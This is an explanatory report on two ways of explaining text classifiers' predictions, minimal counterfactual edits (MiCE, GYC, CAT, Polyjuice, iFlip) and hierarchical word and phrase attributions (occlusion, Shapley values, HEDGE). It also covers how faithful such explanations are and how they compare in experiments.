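# Minimal edits and hierarchical attributions: two ways to explain a text model's prediction, and where they disagree

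## Two explanations of one prediction: a change that reverses it, and a score for each phrase

A text classifier is a model that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, file newsgroup posts by topic, or pick one of four answers to a reading question. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and people can't tell from the numbers inside a network why it labelled a given review negative. This report covers two of the many ways to explain such predictions. A *minimal edit* is a small change to the text that makes the model give a different label. A *hierarchical attribution* is a set of scores for words, phrases and clauses that shows how much each contributed to the label and how the scores change as words combine.

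### The prediction and its numbers

The *predictor* is the model whose prediction is being explained. For a text x, it computes one number per label. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) calls these numbers unnormalised scores and writes them as s(x). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction.

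An explanation can change depending on which of these outputs it uses. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, which the softmax converts to 88% and 12%. If blanking out a word lowers the positive score to 0, the probability of positive falls to 50%. If the positive score had started at 6 and dropped by the same two points, the probability would have fallen only from 99.8% to 98.2%, and the label would have stayed positive.

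The predictor can also be a general-purpose language model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompts a model to act as a sentiment classifier and answer only "positive" or "negative". Users of some commercial models can see only this answer, not the probabilities behind it.

Minimal edits and attributions both explain a single prediction. Explaining the prediction for one review can suggest a claim about the whole model, such as that it relies on star ratings across thousands of reviews, but cannot establish it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that trace a prediction to training examples from methods that trace it to parts of the input. Minimal edits and attributions both work on the input.

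### The nearest text with another label

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, state the task of finding an edit as a constrained search:

x′ = arg min dist(x, c), over all texts c for which f(c) = y′

Here f(c) is the label that the predictor gives to c, and y′ is the *contrast label*, some label other than the one x received. The result is the text closest to x among all texts that get the contrast label. Papers also call it a counterfactual explanation or a contrastive edit. *CoCoGEC* (2026) applies this definition to models that correct grammar.

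Closeness is usually measured in words. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the number of words in the original gives the *edit size*. A method's *flip rate* is the share of inputs for which its edit produces the contrast label. Wang and colleagues add that the new text should read fluently, and that several different edits of one input reveal more than a single edit.

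Search methods can find the smallest edit that reverses a prediction only in tiny cases. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a sentence of thirteen words allows about 390,000 single substitutions and some 70 billion double ones, even without insertions. In practice, the methods look for a small edit rather than the smallest. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, acknowledge that this is true of their own system, MiCE. Under a strict standard, no part of the edit would be enough to flip the label by itself, but checking this takes too much computation for them to meet that standard. In one of their examples, the model predicts that Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home "by train". The edit that changes the answer to "on foot" replaces a meeting at the train station with a meeting at Ann's home on foot. It also changes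 "our town" to "our house", which may have had nothing to do with the flip.

A *self-generated edit* is one that a language model writes to reverse its own prediction. The model then has to classify the edited text in a fresh conversation, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) requires, because its first answer could otherwise influence its second.

Minimal edits resemble adversarial examples, the small changes that attackers use to fool a classifier without changing the true label. But a minimal edit is meant to explain a prediction, so it may change what the text means, as swapping "terrible" for "great" does, and the classifier may be right both before and after the edit.

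### Why the drawer and not the bed

The case for edits as explanations comes from a long line of work in philosophy and cognitive science, which holds that people explain things by contrast. Someone who asks "why p?" nearly always means "why p and not q?", and the right answer depends on q.

Ross and colleagues illustrate this with a question: where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use? The answer is the drawer. If someone expected "on the bed", the explanation is that a pillow case on a bed is in use. That doesn't help someone who expected "in the laundry hamper", because a pillow case there isn't in use either. The hamper is wrong because its pillow cases are dirty. The corresponding edits are deleting "not", which changes the answer to the bed, and replacing "clean" with "dirty", which changes it to the hamper. Each edit changes one of the question's 13 words, so the edit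 size is about 0.08.

This example is a thought experiment, not the output of a model, but it shows that we can't say which word matters for "the drawer" until we name the alternative. With two labels there is only one alternative, so the issue is easy to miss. A classifier with six topics has five alternatives to every prediction, and which words matter is a separate question for each.

### Dividing the credit among the words

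An *attribution* is a number that measures how much a word or phrase contributed to a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the word attributions for a text of n words as a list a₁, …, aₙ and names several families of methods for computing them. The simplest is *occlusion*, which blanks out a word or phrase p, runs the predictor again and records the drop in its output.

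φ(p, x) = s(x) − s(x with p blanked out)

In practice, the method replaces p with a padding token, a filler symbol without meaning. When the phrase is a single word, the method is also called leave-one-out.

Occlusion can underrate words when several of them support the same prediction. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", blanking out either one may change very little, because the other is enough to keep the prediction positive. Both words then get low scores, and the scores don't show why the model predicted positive.

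The *Shapley value* handles this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out the gains of a group of players in a game, and here the players are words. Imagine the words entering an empty text one by one in random order. Each time word i enters, note how much the output changes, and then average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

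The sum runs over every set S of words that does not contain i. Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the predictor's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of word orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. The Shapley values of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation because a sentence of twenty words has about a million subsets, so practical methods estimate the value from a sample.

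### What "not" does to "interesting"

This sum also causes a problem, which Jin and colleagues illustrate with the phrase "not interesting". In an invented example where positive outputs favour the label "positive", the model outputs 0 with both words blanked out, −1 for "not" alone, +2 for "interesting" alone and −3 for the two together.

| Score | "not" | "interesting" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
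| Occlusion | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Shapley value | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Output on the word alone | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, because the phrase is less negative without it. Its Shapley value is zero. Neither row shows that the predictor treats "interesting" as praise and that "not" reverses it.

In "dull film", "dull" alone scores −3, "film" alone scores 0, and the two together score −3. The Shapley values are −3 and 0, the same as before. Adding up these word scores therefore cannot distinguish the earlier phrase, which contains a reversal, from "dull film", where "dull" accounts for the whole score.

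What separates the two cases is the *interaction*, the effect of two words or phrases together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For "not interesting" it is −3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −4. For "dull film" it is 0. In a longer text the other words matter too, so Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, compute the same difference with a set S of the surrounding phrases present:

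γ(j₁, j₂, S) = v(S ∪ {j₁, j₂}) − v(S ∪ {j₁}) − v(S ∪ {j₂}) + v(S)

They then average over the choices of S, with weights much like those in the Shapley value.

According to Jin and colleagues, any such comparison can measure what combining two phrases adds only if each phrase's score excludes the other's influence. They call this property *context independence*, meaning that a phrase keeps the same score whatever words surround it. As the table shows, occlusion lacks this property, because it gives "interesting" −2 next to "not" but would give it +2 alone.

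### "A waste of good performance"

A *hierarchical attribution* scores nested groups of words, from single words up to the whole text. Another option is to list the interaction of every pair of words, but Sun points out that isolated pairs often make little sense to a reader.

Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a fragment of a film review, "a waste of good performance", which the predictor labels negative. They first apply two older methods. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the predictor's outputs on many copies of the text with random words removed, picks out "waste". Contextual decomposition, which splits the values inside the network into a part due to a phrase and a remainder, picks out "waste of". Both answers are sensible, but neither explains how the predictor handled "good".

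HEDGE, their own method, starts with the whole text and splits one group of words in two at each step, so that after four splits each of the five words is separate. Every group gets a score. The groups are stacked in rows, and reading the picture from the bottom up shows how the words combine. The most important group is "waste of good", in the middle of the stack. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, adding "waste" turns the group "of good" negative. The picture therefore shows both the positive part and the point where it changes sign, which the word scores for "not interesting" did not show.

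The grouping is a little odd, though, because "good" belongs grammatically with "performance". HEDGE splits the text wherever it measures the weakest interaction, regardless of grammar, so the odd grouping may reflect how the network combines the words. It may also come from the method's approximations, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output, and *plausible* if it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome,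 because nothing about it would make the judge doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the predictor is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help users make better decisions, because the highlights look more sensible next to correct predictions, even though they would have no connection with how the predictor works. They conclude from this and similar arguments that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model.

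*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does not follow this advice. It compares its attribution method's scores on 150 texts with the words that human annotators marked as decisive, and presents the results as gains in fidelity. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this comparison measures plausibility. The distinction also matters in practice, since Sun found a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one common test of faithfulness.

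Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring this by how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. People can be the observers without breaking the rule above, because the test compares their predictions with the model's actual output.

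### Texts unlike any the model has seen

Occlusion, Shapley values and interactions all need the predictor's output for texts with words missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that every importance score rests on a comparison with such texts, even if unstated. Removing words tends to create an *off-distribution input*, a text unlike those the model learned from. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of cutting "The movie was bad" to "movie bad".

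Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and someone then scores a word by replacing it with a blank symbol. Every score depends on the classifier's output for the blank, which never occurred in training. That output depends largely on the random numbers with which training began and on the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues grant that the replacement caused the change in output, but they object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and here it mostly doesn't.

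Minimal edits have a milder form of the problem. MiCE aims for fluency because a good edit reads like ordinary text, but a clumsy edit can flip the label through its strange wording rather than its meaning.

A minimal edit explains a prediction by showing what would change it. It consists of an altered text and the label the predictor gives that text, and each edit applies to only one contrast label. A hierarchical attribution explains the same prediction by scoring how much each word and phrase contributed to it. The method computes these scores from altered texts, which need not change the label.

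## Searching for a small edit that changes the prediction

A program searching for a minimal edit has to choose which words to change, what to replace them with, and when to stop. MiCE, a system by Ross and colleagues, chooses the words by how sensitive the predictor is to them, takes the replacements from a second language model, and stops when the predictor outputs the contrast label. Other methods delete words without replacing them, or take the new text from a generator independent of the predictor.

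### Training the editor

The second model, the *editor*, is T5, a language model originally trained largely to fill gaps in text. Without further training, T5 fills a gap with whatever fits the surrounding text, so it tends to add more praise to an admiring review. Stage 1 of MiCE trains it to fill gaps according to a label placed at the start of the text.

The program first has to decide where the gaps go. A neural network turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the predictor's score for a label changes when those numbers change slightly. MiCE adds up the absolute values to get one number per token:

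gᵢ = Σₖ | ∂s_y(x) / ∂eᵢₖ |

Here eᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i, and s_y(x) is the predictor's unnormalised score for label y. Because the absolute value discards the sign, a large gᵢ means that the score is sensitive to the token, but not necessarily that the token supports the label.

MiCE then blanks out the tokens with the largest values, puts the label in front of the text and trains T5 to restore the missing words. The share of tokens blanked out varies at random between 20% and 55%. Neighbouring blanks merge into a single gap, which T5 can fill with more or fewer words than the original had. In one newsgroup post, the label "misc" comes first, and the gaps replace "Michael", "inquiry", "bmw mailing list" and five other pieces of text. For reading questions, T5 also gets the question and all the answer options, but only the passage has gaps.

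The labels can be the correct ones from the dataset or the predictor's own outputs. Using the predictor's outputs helps people who want to explain a model but have no labelled data.

In Stage 1, the editor only restores texts to their original wording, so it makes no edits yet. It learns which words tend to fill the gaps in a positive review and which in a negative one. Stage 2 uses this by putting the wrong label in front of the text, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that fit that label.

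### Halving the range

To edit a positive review, MiCE blanks out the tokens to which the prediction is most sensitive and writes the contrast label, "negative", at the start. The editor then fills in the blanks in 15 different ways, and the predictor classifies each result. In the experiments, the contrast label was always the predictor's second most probable label, though a user could pick any other.

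The share of tokens to blank out is hard to choose. The editor can't change enough to flip the label if there are too few gaps, but extra gaps make the edit larger than it needs to be. MiCE searches for the right share by bisection between 0 and 55%. It tries the midpoint, then moves to the lower half of the range if some filling flips the label and to the upper half otherwise, and repeats this four times.

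The last column shows hypothetical results of the fillings for a review of 230 tokens, about the average length in the film review experiments.

| Level | Range | Share blanked out | Tokens | Does any filling flip the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 55% | 27.5% | 63 | yes |
| 2 | 0 to 27.5% | 13.8% | 32 | no |
| 3 | 13.8 to 27.5% | 20.6% | 47 | yes |
| 4 | 13.8 to 20.6% | 17.2% | 40 | no |

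The search ends with the edit from level 3. If every level had produced a flip, the last level would have blanked out 3.4% of the text, or eight tokens. An edit can change fewer tokens than were blanked out, because the editor can put the original word back into a gap.

Bisection assumes that the prediction gets easier to flip as the gaps cover more of the text. That is usually reasonable, but the fillings are random samples, so all 15 at 17.2% could fail to flip the prediction when a sixteenth might have succeeded.

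When no level produces a flip, MiCE keeps the three edited texts with the highest probability of the contrast label and starts another round from each. This beam search, which carries a few promising candidates forward instead of one, runs for at most three rounds. Ross and colleagues say the search stops at the first flip. This must mean the first round that contains a flip, since bisection has to continue to lower levels after one. If several edits succeed, they measure the smallest.

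T5 performs poorly when much of the text is blanked out. Its original training removed only 15% of the tokens, and after about the 28th gap its output tends to break down, for instance by filling gaps out of order. MiCE therefore merges gaps that are only one or two tokens apart. If the output still breaks down, MiCE keeps the usable fillings, restores the original words elsewhere and runs the editor again on the three best results.

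### Results on reviews, newsgroup posts and reading questions

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three predictors, each built on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. The first classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 95.9% accuracy. The second sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into six topics with 85.3% accuracy, and the third answered multiple-choice reading questions from the RACE dataset with 84% accuracy. The team made edits for 5,000 reviews, 7,307 posts and 4,934 questions.

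The paper also tests weaker versions of the method to find out which parts matter. Each table cell gives the flip rate followed by the mean edit size.

| Version of MiCE | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, predictor's labels | 100%, 0.173 | 99.2%, 0.261 | 91.5%, 0.331 |
| Gradient masking, correct labels | 100%, 0.185 | 99.2%, 0.271 | 94.5%, 0.335 |
| Random masking, predictor's labels | 100%, 0.257 | 96.8%, 0.378 | 79.9%, 0.440 |
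| Random masking, correct labels | 100%, 0.302 | 96.5%, 0.370 | 80.1%, 0.440 |
| No Stage 1 | 99.5%, 0.360 | 94.1%, 0.418 | – |

The last cell is empty because T5 without further training doesn't produce usable fillings for the question format.

The versions differ in edit size but hardly in flip rate on IMDB, where there are only two labels and even an editor that skipped Stage 1 nearly always flips the prediction. Choosing the Stage 1 gaps at random instead of by gradient raises the edit size from 0.173 to 0.257 on IMDB, and on RACE it also lowers the flip rate by more than ten points.

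Even the best version makes fairly large edits. It changes 17.3% of the words on average, or about 40 words in a 230-word review, and a reader who wants to know why the prediction changed has to find the important changes among them. But many edits are smaller. In the version with gradient masking and correct labels, 902 of the 5,000 edits changed no more than 5% of the words. For one long, admiring review, the prediction became negative when MiCE changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10.

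To measure fluency, Ross and colleagues compared T5's loss when predicting each word from the rest of the text, before and after the edit. The ratio of the edited text's loss to the original's should be 1.0 if the two are equally natural, and the best version scored between 0.968 and 0.981. They take this as a sign that the edits resemble ordinary text, but the evidence is weak because T5 also wrote the edits. A ratio slightly below one means that T5 predicts the edited text a little better than the original, as one would expect when the new wording is its own.

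The labels at the start of the text reduce edit size most when both stages use them. On IMDB, the mean edit size was 0.369 with no labels, 0.362 with labels only in Stage 2, 0.327 with labels only in Stage 1, and 0.173 with labels in both. The interaction, calculated as for "not interesting", is 0.173 − 0.327 − 0.362 + 0.369 = −0.147, so most of the reduction comes from the combination. This makes sense, since an editor that never trained with labels can make little use of one in Stage 2, and an editor that did train with them benefits little from that training if the label is missing.

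Without any labels, MiCE still flipped the prediction for 99.4% of the reviews. Ross and colleagues suggest that the search runs long enough to find a flip with almost any editor, and that a trained editor needs fewer gaps.

This search takes a lot of computation. The first round starts from one text and tries 15 fillings at each of four levels, so the editor writes 60 texts and the predictor classifies them all. Each later round starts from three candidates and needs 180 texts, so three rounds need at most 420. Editing a film review took about 15 seconds on average, or about 21 hours for the 5,000 reviews, not including the time to train the editor.

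### Deleting words until the label changes

A simpler search only removes words. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) proposed this for classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Staff at companies that use these classifiers have to justify individual decisions to customers. A list of every word's weight would not help them, because the models use tens of thousands of words or more.

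Their explanation is a set of words E from the document D that meets two conditions:

C(D \ E) ≠ C(D), and C(D \ E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ inside E

C is the label the classifier gives, and D \ E is the document with every occurrence of the words in E removed. Removing all the words in E changes the label, but removing only some of them does not. In one example, the classifier stops labeling a page as adult content when the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" are all removed. "Welcome" makes sense here because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

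For a classifier that adds up word weights, it is easy to find a small set of words whose removal changes the prediction. Suppose a page has a total score of 4, where anything above 0 counts as adult content. "Adult" contributes 3, "erotic" contributes 2, "welcome" contributes 1 and the remaining words contribute −2. Removing the largest contributions first takes the score from 4 to 1 and then to −1. The explanation is "adult" and "erotic" together, since removing either one alone leaves the score above 0. More complicated classifiers need a search, but it requires only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

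The definition guarantees that no part of the explanation is superfluous, which MiCE cannot do. It also keeps explanations short, often about a dozen words. But deleting words can only remove evidence. If a page is classified as harmless because nothing on it suggests otherwise, removing words cannot change the prediction to objectionable, and Martens and Provost set such cases aside as a different problem. Similarly, deleting "terrible" from "a terrible film" leaves "a film", which contains no evidence for a "positive" prediction.

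They also worked with classifiers that represent a document by its word counts and ignore word order. Removing a word sets its count to zero, which is normal for these classifiers because most words are absent from most documents. But removing a word from a sentence gives a neural network that reads whole sentences an input unlike those it was trained on.

### Steering a generator from the inside

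*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) uses GPT-2, a language model that writes one token at a time, to generate the new text. As it writes, GPT-2 stores numbers that represent the preceding text, called keys and values, which influence each next token. The paper's method, GYC, changes these stored numbers without changing the model's weights.

GYC begins by adjusting them until GPT-2 reproduces the original sentence. Doing this for all the words at once failed, because the adjustments concentrated on the end of the sentence and the start never came right. GYC therefore works from left to right, moving on when a word is correct and going back if an earlier one slips. Then it lowers the weight on copying from 1 to 0.02 and adjusts the numbers further towards a higher score for the contrast label. The full objective is a weighted sum:

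L = λ_p × (similarity to the original) + λ_r × (score for the contrast label) + λ_H × (variety)

The last term rewards variety among the samples, so that GPT-2 doesn't just keep producing the original.

GYC uses gradients from the classifier when it can compute them. Computing them requires the classifier and GPT-2 to share a vocabulary, which Madaan and colleagues achieved with a simple classifier that averages word embeddings. Otherwise, GYC samples whole sentences and treats the classifier's score as a reward, so it can also work with a classifier that returns only scores.

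Because GPT-2 rewrites the whole sentence, GYC can rephrase it freely. For example, "I am very disappointed with the service" becomes "I am very pleased to get a good service". It can also lose the original meaning, as when "I have a great experience here" becomes "I have this dish". On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, 70% of its sentences had a new label, compared with 43% on news headlines from the AG News dataset. Madaan and colleagues measured this with a separate classifier from the one that steered the text, so the percentages measure how often the sentence changed category in general, not how often it flipped the predictor. Reconstruction also takes a lot of computation for long sentences, and their Yelp sentences had at most 15 words.

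### Changing one word and naming the topics that moved

*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) went back to changing individual words. Its method, CAT, ranks the words with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. CAT masks the important words or inserts a mask next to them, and BERT, an earlier gap-filling model, generates candidates to fill each mask without further training. CAT keeps the best candidates and repeats the process if one change is not enough.

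What sets CAT apart is how it ranks candidates. Chemmengath and colleagues trained classifiers for 42 topics, such as medicine, hockey and cryptography, on news headlines and newsgroup posts. Each candidate edit gets the score

largest topic change − β × (number of topics changed) + λ × (score of the best other label) + η × fluency − ν × (number of word changes)

so CAT prefers an edit that clearly moves a few topics. It then reports those topics with the edit.

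The methods produce different edits for the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", which a classifier had labeled science and technology. To change the label to business, CAT replaces "file" with "tax" and reports that the headline is now more about entertainment and politics and less about cryptography. MiCE ends the headline with "illegal film - Investors", and GYC produces "Movie Studios to sue juveniles psychiatrically".

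CAT's edits were also much smaller across 500 texts from each of four datasets when the classifiers were RoBERTa models. DBpedia contains encyclopaedia entries, and NLI contains pairs of sentences, where the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither.

| Dataset | MiCE: flip rate, edit size | MiCE without Stage 1 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100%, 0.42 | 98%, 0.52 | 100%, 0.19 |
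| Yelp | 99%, 0.35 | 97%, 0.41 | 100%, 0.11 |
| DBpedia | 81%, 0.28 | 75%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.09 |
| NLI | 100%, 0.25 | 99%, 0.29 | 100%, 0.07 |

Part of the gap arises because MiCE has to reach a particular contrast label, while CAT can use whichever other label is easiest to reach, which is a big advantage with DBpedia's 14 categories. Someone who asks why a text was labelled science and not sport may get an edit from CAT that changes the label to business. The MiCE figures are still a useful outside check. Its fine-tuning helped on every dataset, but by far less than the halving of edit size that Ross and colleagues found on IMDB.

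In a small timing test that adjusted for text length, CAT took 2.37 seconds per edit, MiCE took 1.17 and GYC took 10.69. The MiCE figure excludes the time to train its editor.

The topics deserve more caution than the edits. When CAT changes "chrome" to "rust" in a sentence about a sink, its output shows an increase in the topic of space, which Chemmengath and colleagues explain by noting that rust is an important issue in space exploration. But separate classifiers produce the topic scores, so a given edit would get the same scores whatever the predictor was. The scores therefore describe the edit and can't establish what the predictor responded to.

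### A generator that ignores the predictor

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates writing the variants from choosing among them. It uses a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences to turn one sentence into a related one, without using any predictor. A user can choose the type of change with one of eight control codes, including negation, insertion, deletion and a change of quantity, and can use blanks to mark where the change should go. For example, given "It is great for kids", the negation code, and blanks before "great" and in place of "kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for children".

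The codes matter because an ordinary gap-filling model rarely negates a sentence without one. The models Wu and colleagues used for comparison filled a blank before "great" with "also" or "fun and". Polyjuice's variants were fairly close to the originals, and crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of them, depending on the dataset, likely to have been written by a native speaker.

Ignoring the predictor has an advantage, because variants that don't change the label can also be informative. Wu and colleagues tested a predictor that labels NLI sentence pairs. It labeled the pair "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and "This woman is looking out the window" neutral. Changing "is" to "isn't" in the second sentence changed the label to contradiction, but changing it to "is not" left the label neutral. A search that stops at the first flip would have found only one of these edits and missed the comparison.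 Wu and colleagues then negated 895 other sentences and found that the two forms flipped the label about equally often, around 43% of the time, whereas replacing a word like "the" with "no" flipped it in 93% of cases.

When used to explain a particular prediction, though, Polyjuice may produce nothing that flips the label. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that its variants explain a model only after someone filters them by their effect on that model. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) also had to filter Polyjuice's output. To change references to sensitive attributes in a text, it generated 16 variants, half with blanks over the relevant words, then filtered and ranked them and tried up to five more times if none was valid. Some variants still contained the word "BLANK". Polyjuice also needs sentence pairs for training,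 and *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that many classification tasks have none.

### When gradients are still worth having

MiCE uses gradients only to decide where the gaps go, and tests each edit by running the predictor. The gradients mostly save computation. Occlusion could rank the words instead, but it would take 230 runs for a review of 230 tokens and 690 for the three candidates in a round, compared with three backward passes using gradients. The predictor's probabilities are harder to replace, because MiCE uses them to pick the three candidates for the next round. If the predictor returns only a label, the search can't rank failed edits by how close they came to changing the prediction.

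A search like this still suits a team that runs its own classifier, say for moderating posts or routing customer messages, and wants to explain thousands of predictions, each against a specific contrast label. The team trains the editor once and can use it for every later text, without sending any of the texts outside its own computers. Ross and colleagues note that any model that can fill gaps could replace T5 as the editor. A newer one would probably write better edits.

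The search also makes fewer assumptions about what the predictor responds to. A language model prompted to make a review negative will probably change what a person would, such as the adjectives. If the predictor relies mainly on the rating at the end of the review, the gradient-guided search is more likely to find it.

Training an editor is hard to justify for a handful of texts, or for a predictor available only through a commercial service. In those cases, a prompted language model is the obvious place to start. If a classifier only counts words and the question is why it flagged a document, no editor is needed, because the deletion search gives an answer with no superfluous words.

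## Having a language model write the edit

A user can prompt a language model with the text, its current label and the contrast label, and ask for a small change that would produce the contrast label. The user doesn't have to train an editor or compute gradients. The method has two uses, and a failed edit means something different in each.

A language model can edit the input of a separate classifier, as T5 does in MiCE. The language model has no access to that classifier, so it has to guess which edit will change the label, and a program can ask for another edit if the guess is wrong. A language model can also explain its own prediction with an edit, called a self-generated edit. In this case, the explanation is false if the edit doesn't change the model's own label.

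### Editing the input of another classifier

The simplest method is to send the language model a single request. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) start this way in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. They give the model the text, the classifier's label and a short hint about the task, and ask it to flip the label with minimal changes to the text.

Edits written by a language model usually read well, but many of them don't flip the label. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on a BERT classifier with two datasets. The established methods, which substitute words using information from inside the classifier, were effective at flipping the label. The methods based on language models produced more natural text but often failed to flip it.

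One response is to make the language model name the decisive words before it changes anything. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps. The language model first names hidden features behind the label, such as the text's tone or ambiguity. It then lists the words connected with those features, and finally changes as few of them as it can. A two-step prompt, which follows the same team's 2024 work, skips the hidden features and starts with the list of words.

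*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* gives an example of each kind of prompt for the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". After a direct prompt, the model writes that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". After the two-step prompt, it first lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", and then writes that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience". The direct edit has a size of 7/11 (0.64) and the two-step edit 3/11 (0.27). But when the classifier is a separate model, the list of decisive words is only the language model's guess.

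### Trying again until the classifier agrees

Wang and colleagues' own system, iFlip, checks each attempt against the classifier and repeats the request if it fails:

x′ₖ = G(x, x′ₖ₋₁, y, y′, fₖ)

Here G is the language model, x is the original text, y is its label and y′ is the contrast label. The previous attempt is x′ₖ₋₁, and fₖ is the feedback on it. The loop ends when the classifier returns the contrast label, or after five rounds of revision.

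The feedback can be the probability that the classifier gives to its current label, a list of the words with the highest attributions, or a written critique in which the language model analyses its own attempt and suggests improvements. A combined version uses all three.

Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews, on news articles with four possible topics, and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They compared it with direct prompting and two other methods, CGG and Causal What-Ifs. CGG gives the language model some worked examples and the quarter of the words with the highest attributions. In Causal What-Ifs, the language model reviews its own edits over several rounds without outside feedback.

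The table gives their results for a BERT classifier with LLaMA 3.3 70B as the editor. Each cell contains the flip rate, followed by the similarity in meaning between the original and the edit, where 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 92.4%, 0.87 | 41.6%, 0.71 | 40.2%, 0.90 | 53.4%, 0.93 |
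| CGG | 88.7%, 0.87 | 52.6%, 0.69 | 30.7%, 0.85 | 27.1%, 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2%, 0.79 | 63.6%, 0.46 | 37.2%, 0.82 | 42.0%, 0.90 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 56.6%, 0.82 | 68.0%, 0.86 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100%, 0.90 | 97.5%, 0.46 | 59.2%, 0.86 | 60.2%, 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their settings, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% and lowered similarity by 4.95%. The 78.8% is a relative gain, and it is large partly because some of the older methods' rates were very low. The flip rates for their three language models average about 50% with the older methods and 78% with iFlip using a written critique. Similarity fell much more than average on news topics, from 0.71 with a direct prompt to 0.53 with the critique.

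Most of the improvement seems to come from trying again, and much less from what the feedback contains. With OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of the three editors, a direct prompt flipped the label of 30.8% of the news articles. The loop without feedback, which only kept rewriting until the label changed, flipped 74.2%. Single kinds of feedback flipped between 73.0% and 80.2%, and a list of random words flipped 79.4%. When the editor changed the first sentence of SNLI pairs, random words did better than any real feedback, flipping 67.2%. Random words contain no information about the classifier, so they may help only by making the next attempt different from the last.

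Stopping at the first edit that flips the prediction also matters, because later rounds can undo the flip. Without this rule, OLMo 2 7B's flip rate on film reviews fell from 96.4% to 67.7% when the feedback was the classifier's confidence.

### The ballerina who hates this

SNLI is the hardest of the three datasets, and one failure on it shows how the loop can go wrong. The first sentence describes a ballerina on the toes of one foot, with an arm in the air and a leg lifted behind her. The second is "The ballerina hates this". The classifier labels the pair a contradiction, and the language model has to edit the first sentence to change the label to neutral.

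In the first round, the language model adds a look of intense concentration and a city outside the studio window. Later rounds move the ballerina to a packed theatre, a park at sunrise and a city stage. By the fifth round, she is on a beach among laughing crowds, with skyscrapers in the distance. The description has grown from 22 words to 74, but the label is still contradiction.

None of the new detail bears on whether she hates what she is doing. Arguably the original pair was already neutral, since a dancer can hold a pose and hate it, so the language model had nothing sensible to fix. The classifier may be responding to "hates". If so, rewriting the other sentence was unlikely to help. A person reading the failed edits could suspect this and test it by changing "hates", but the loop was allowed to edit only the first sentence.

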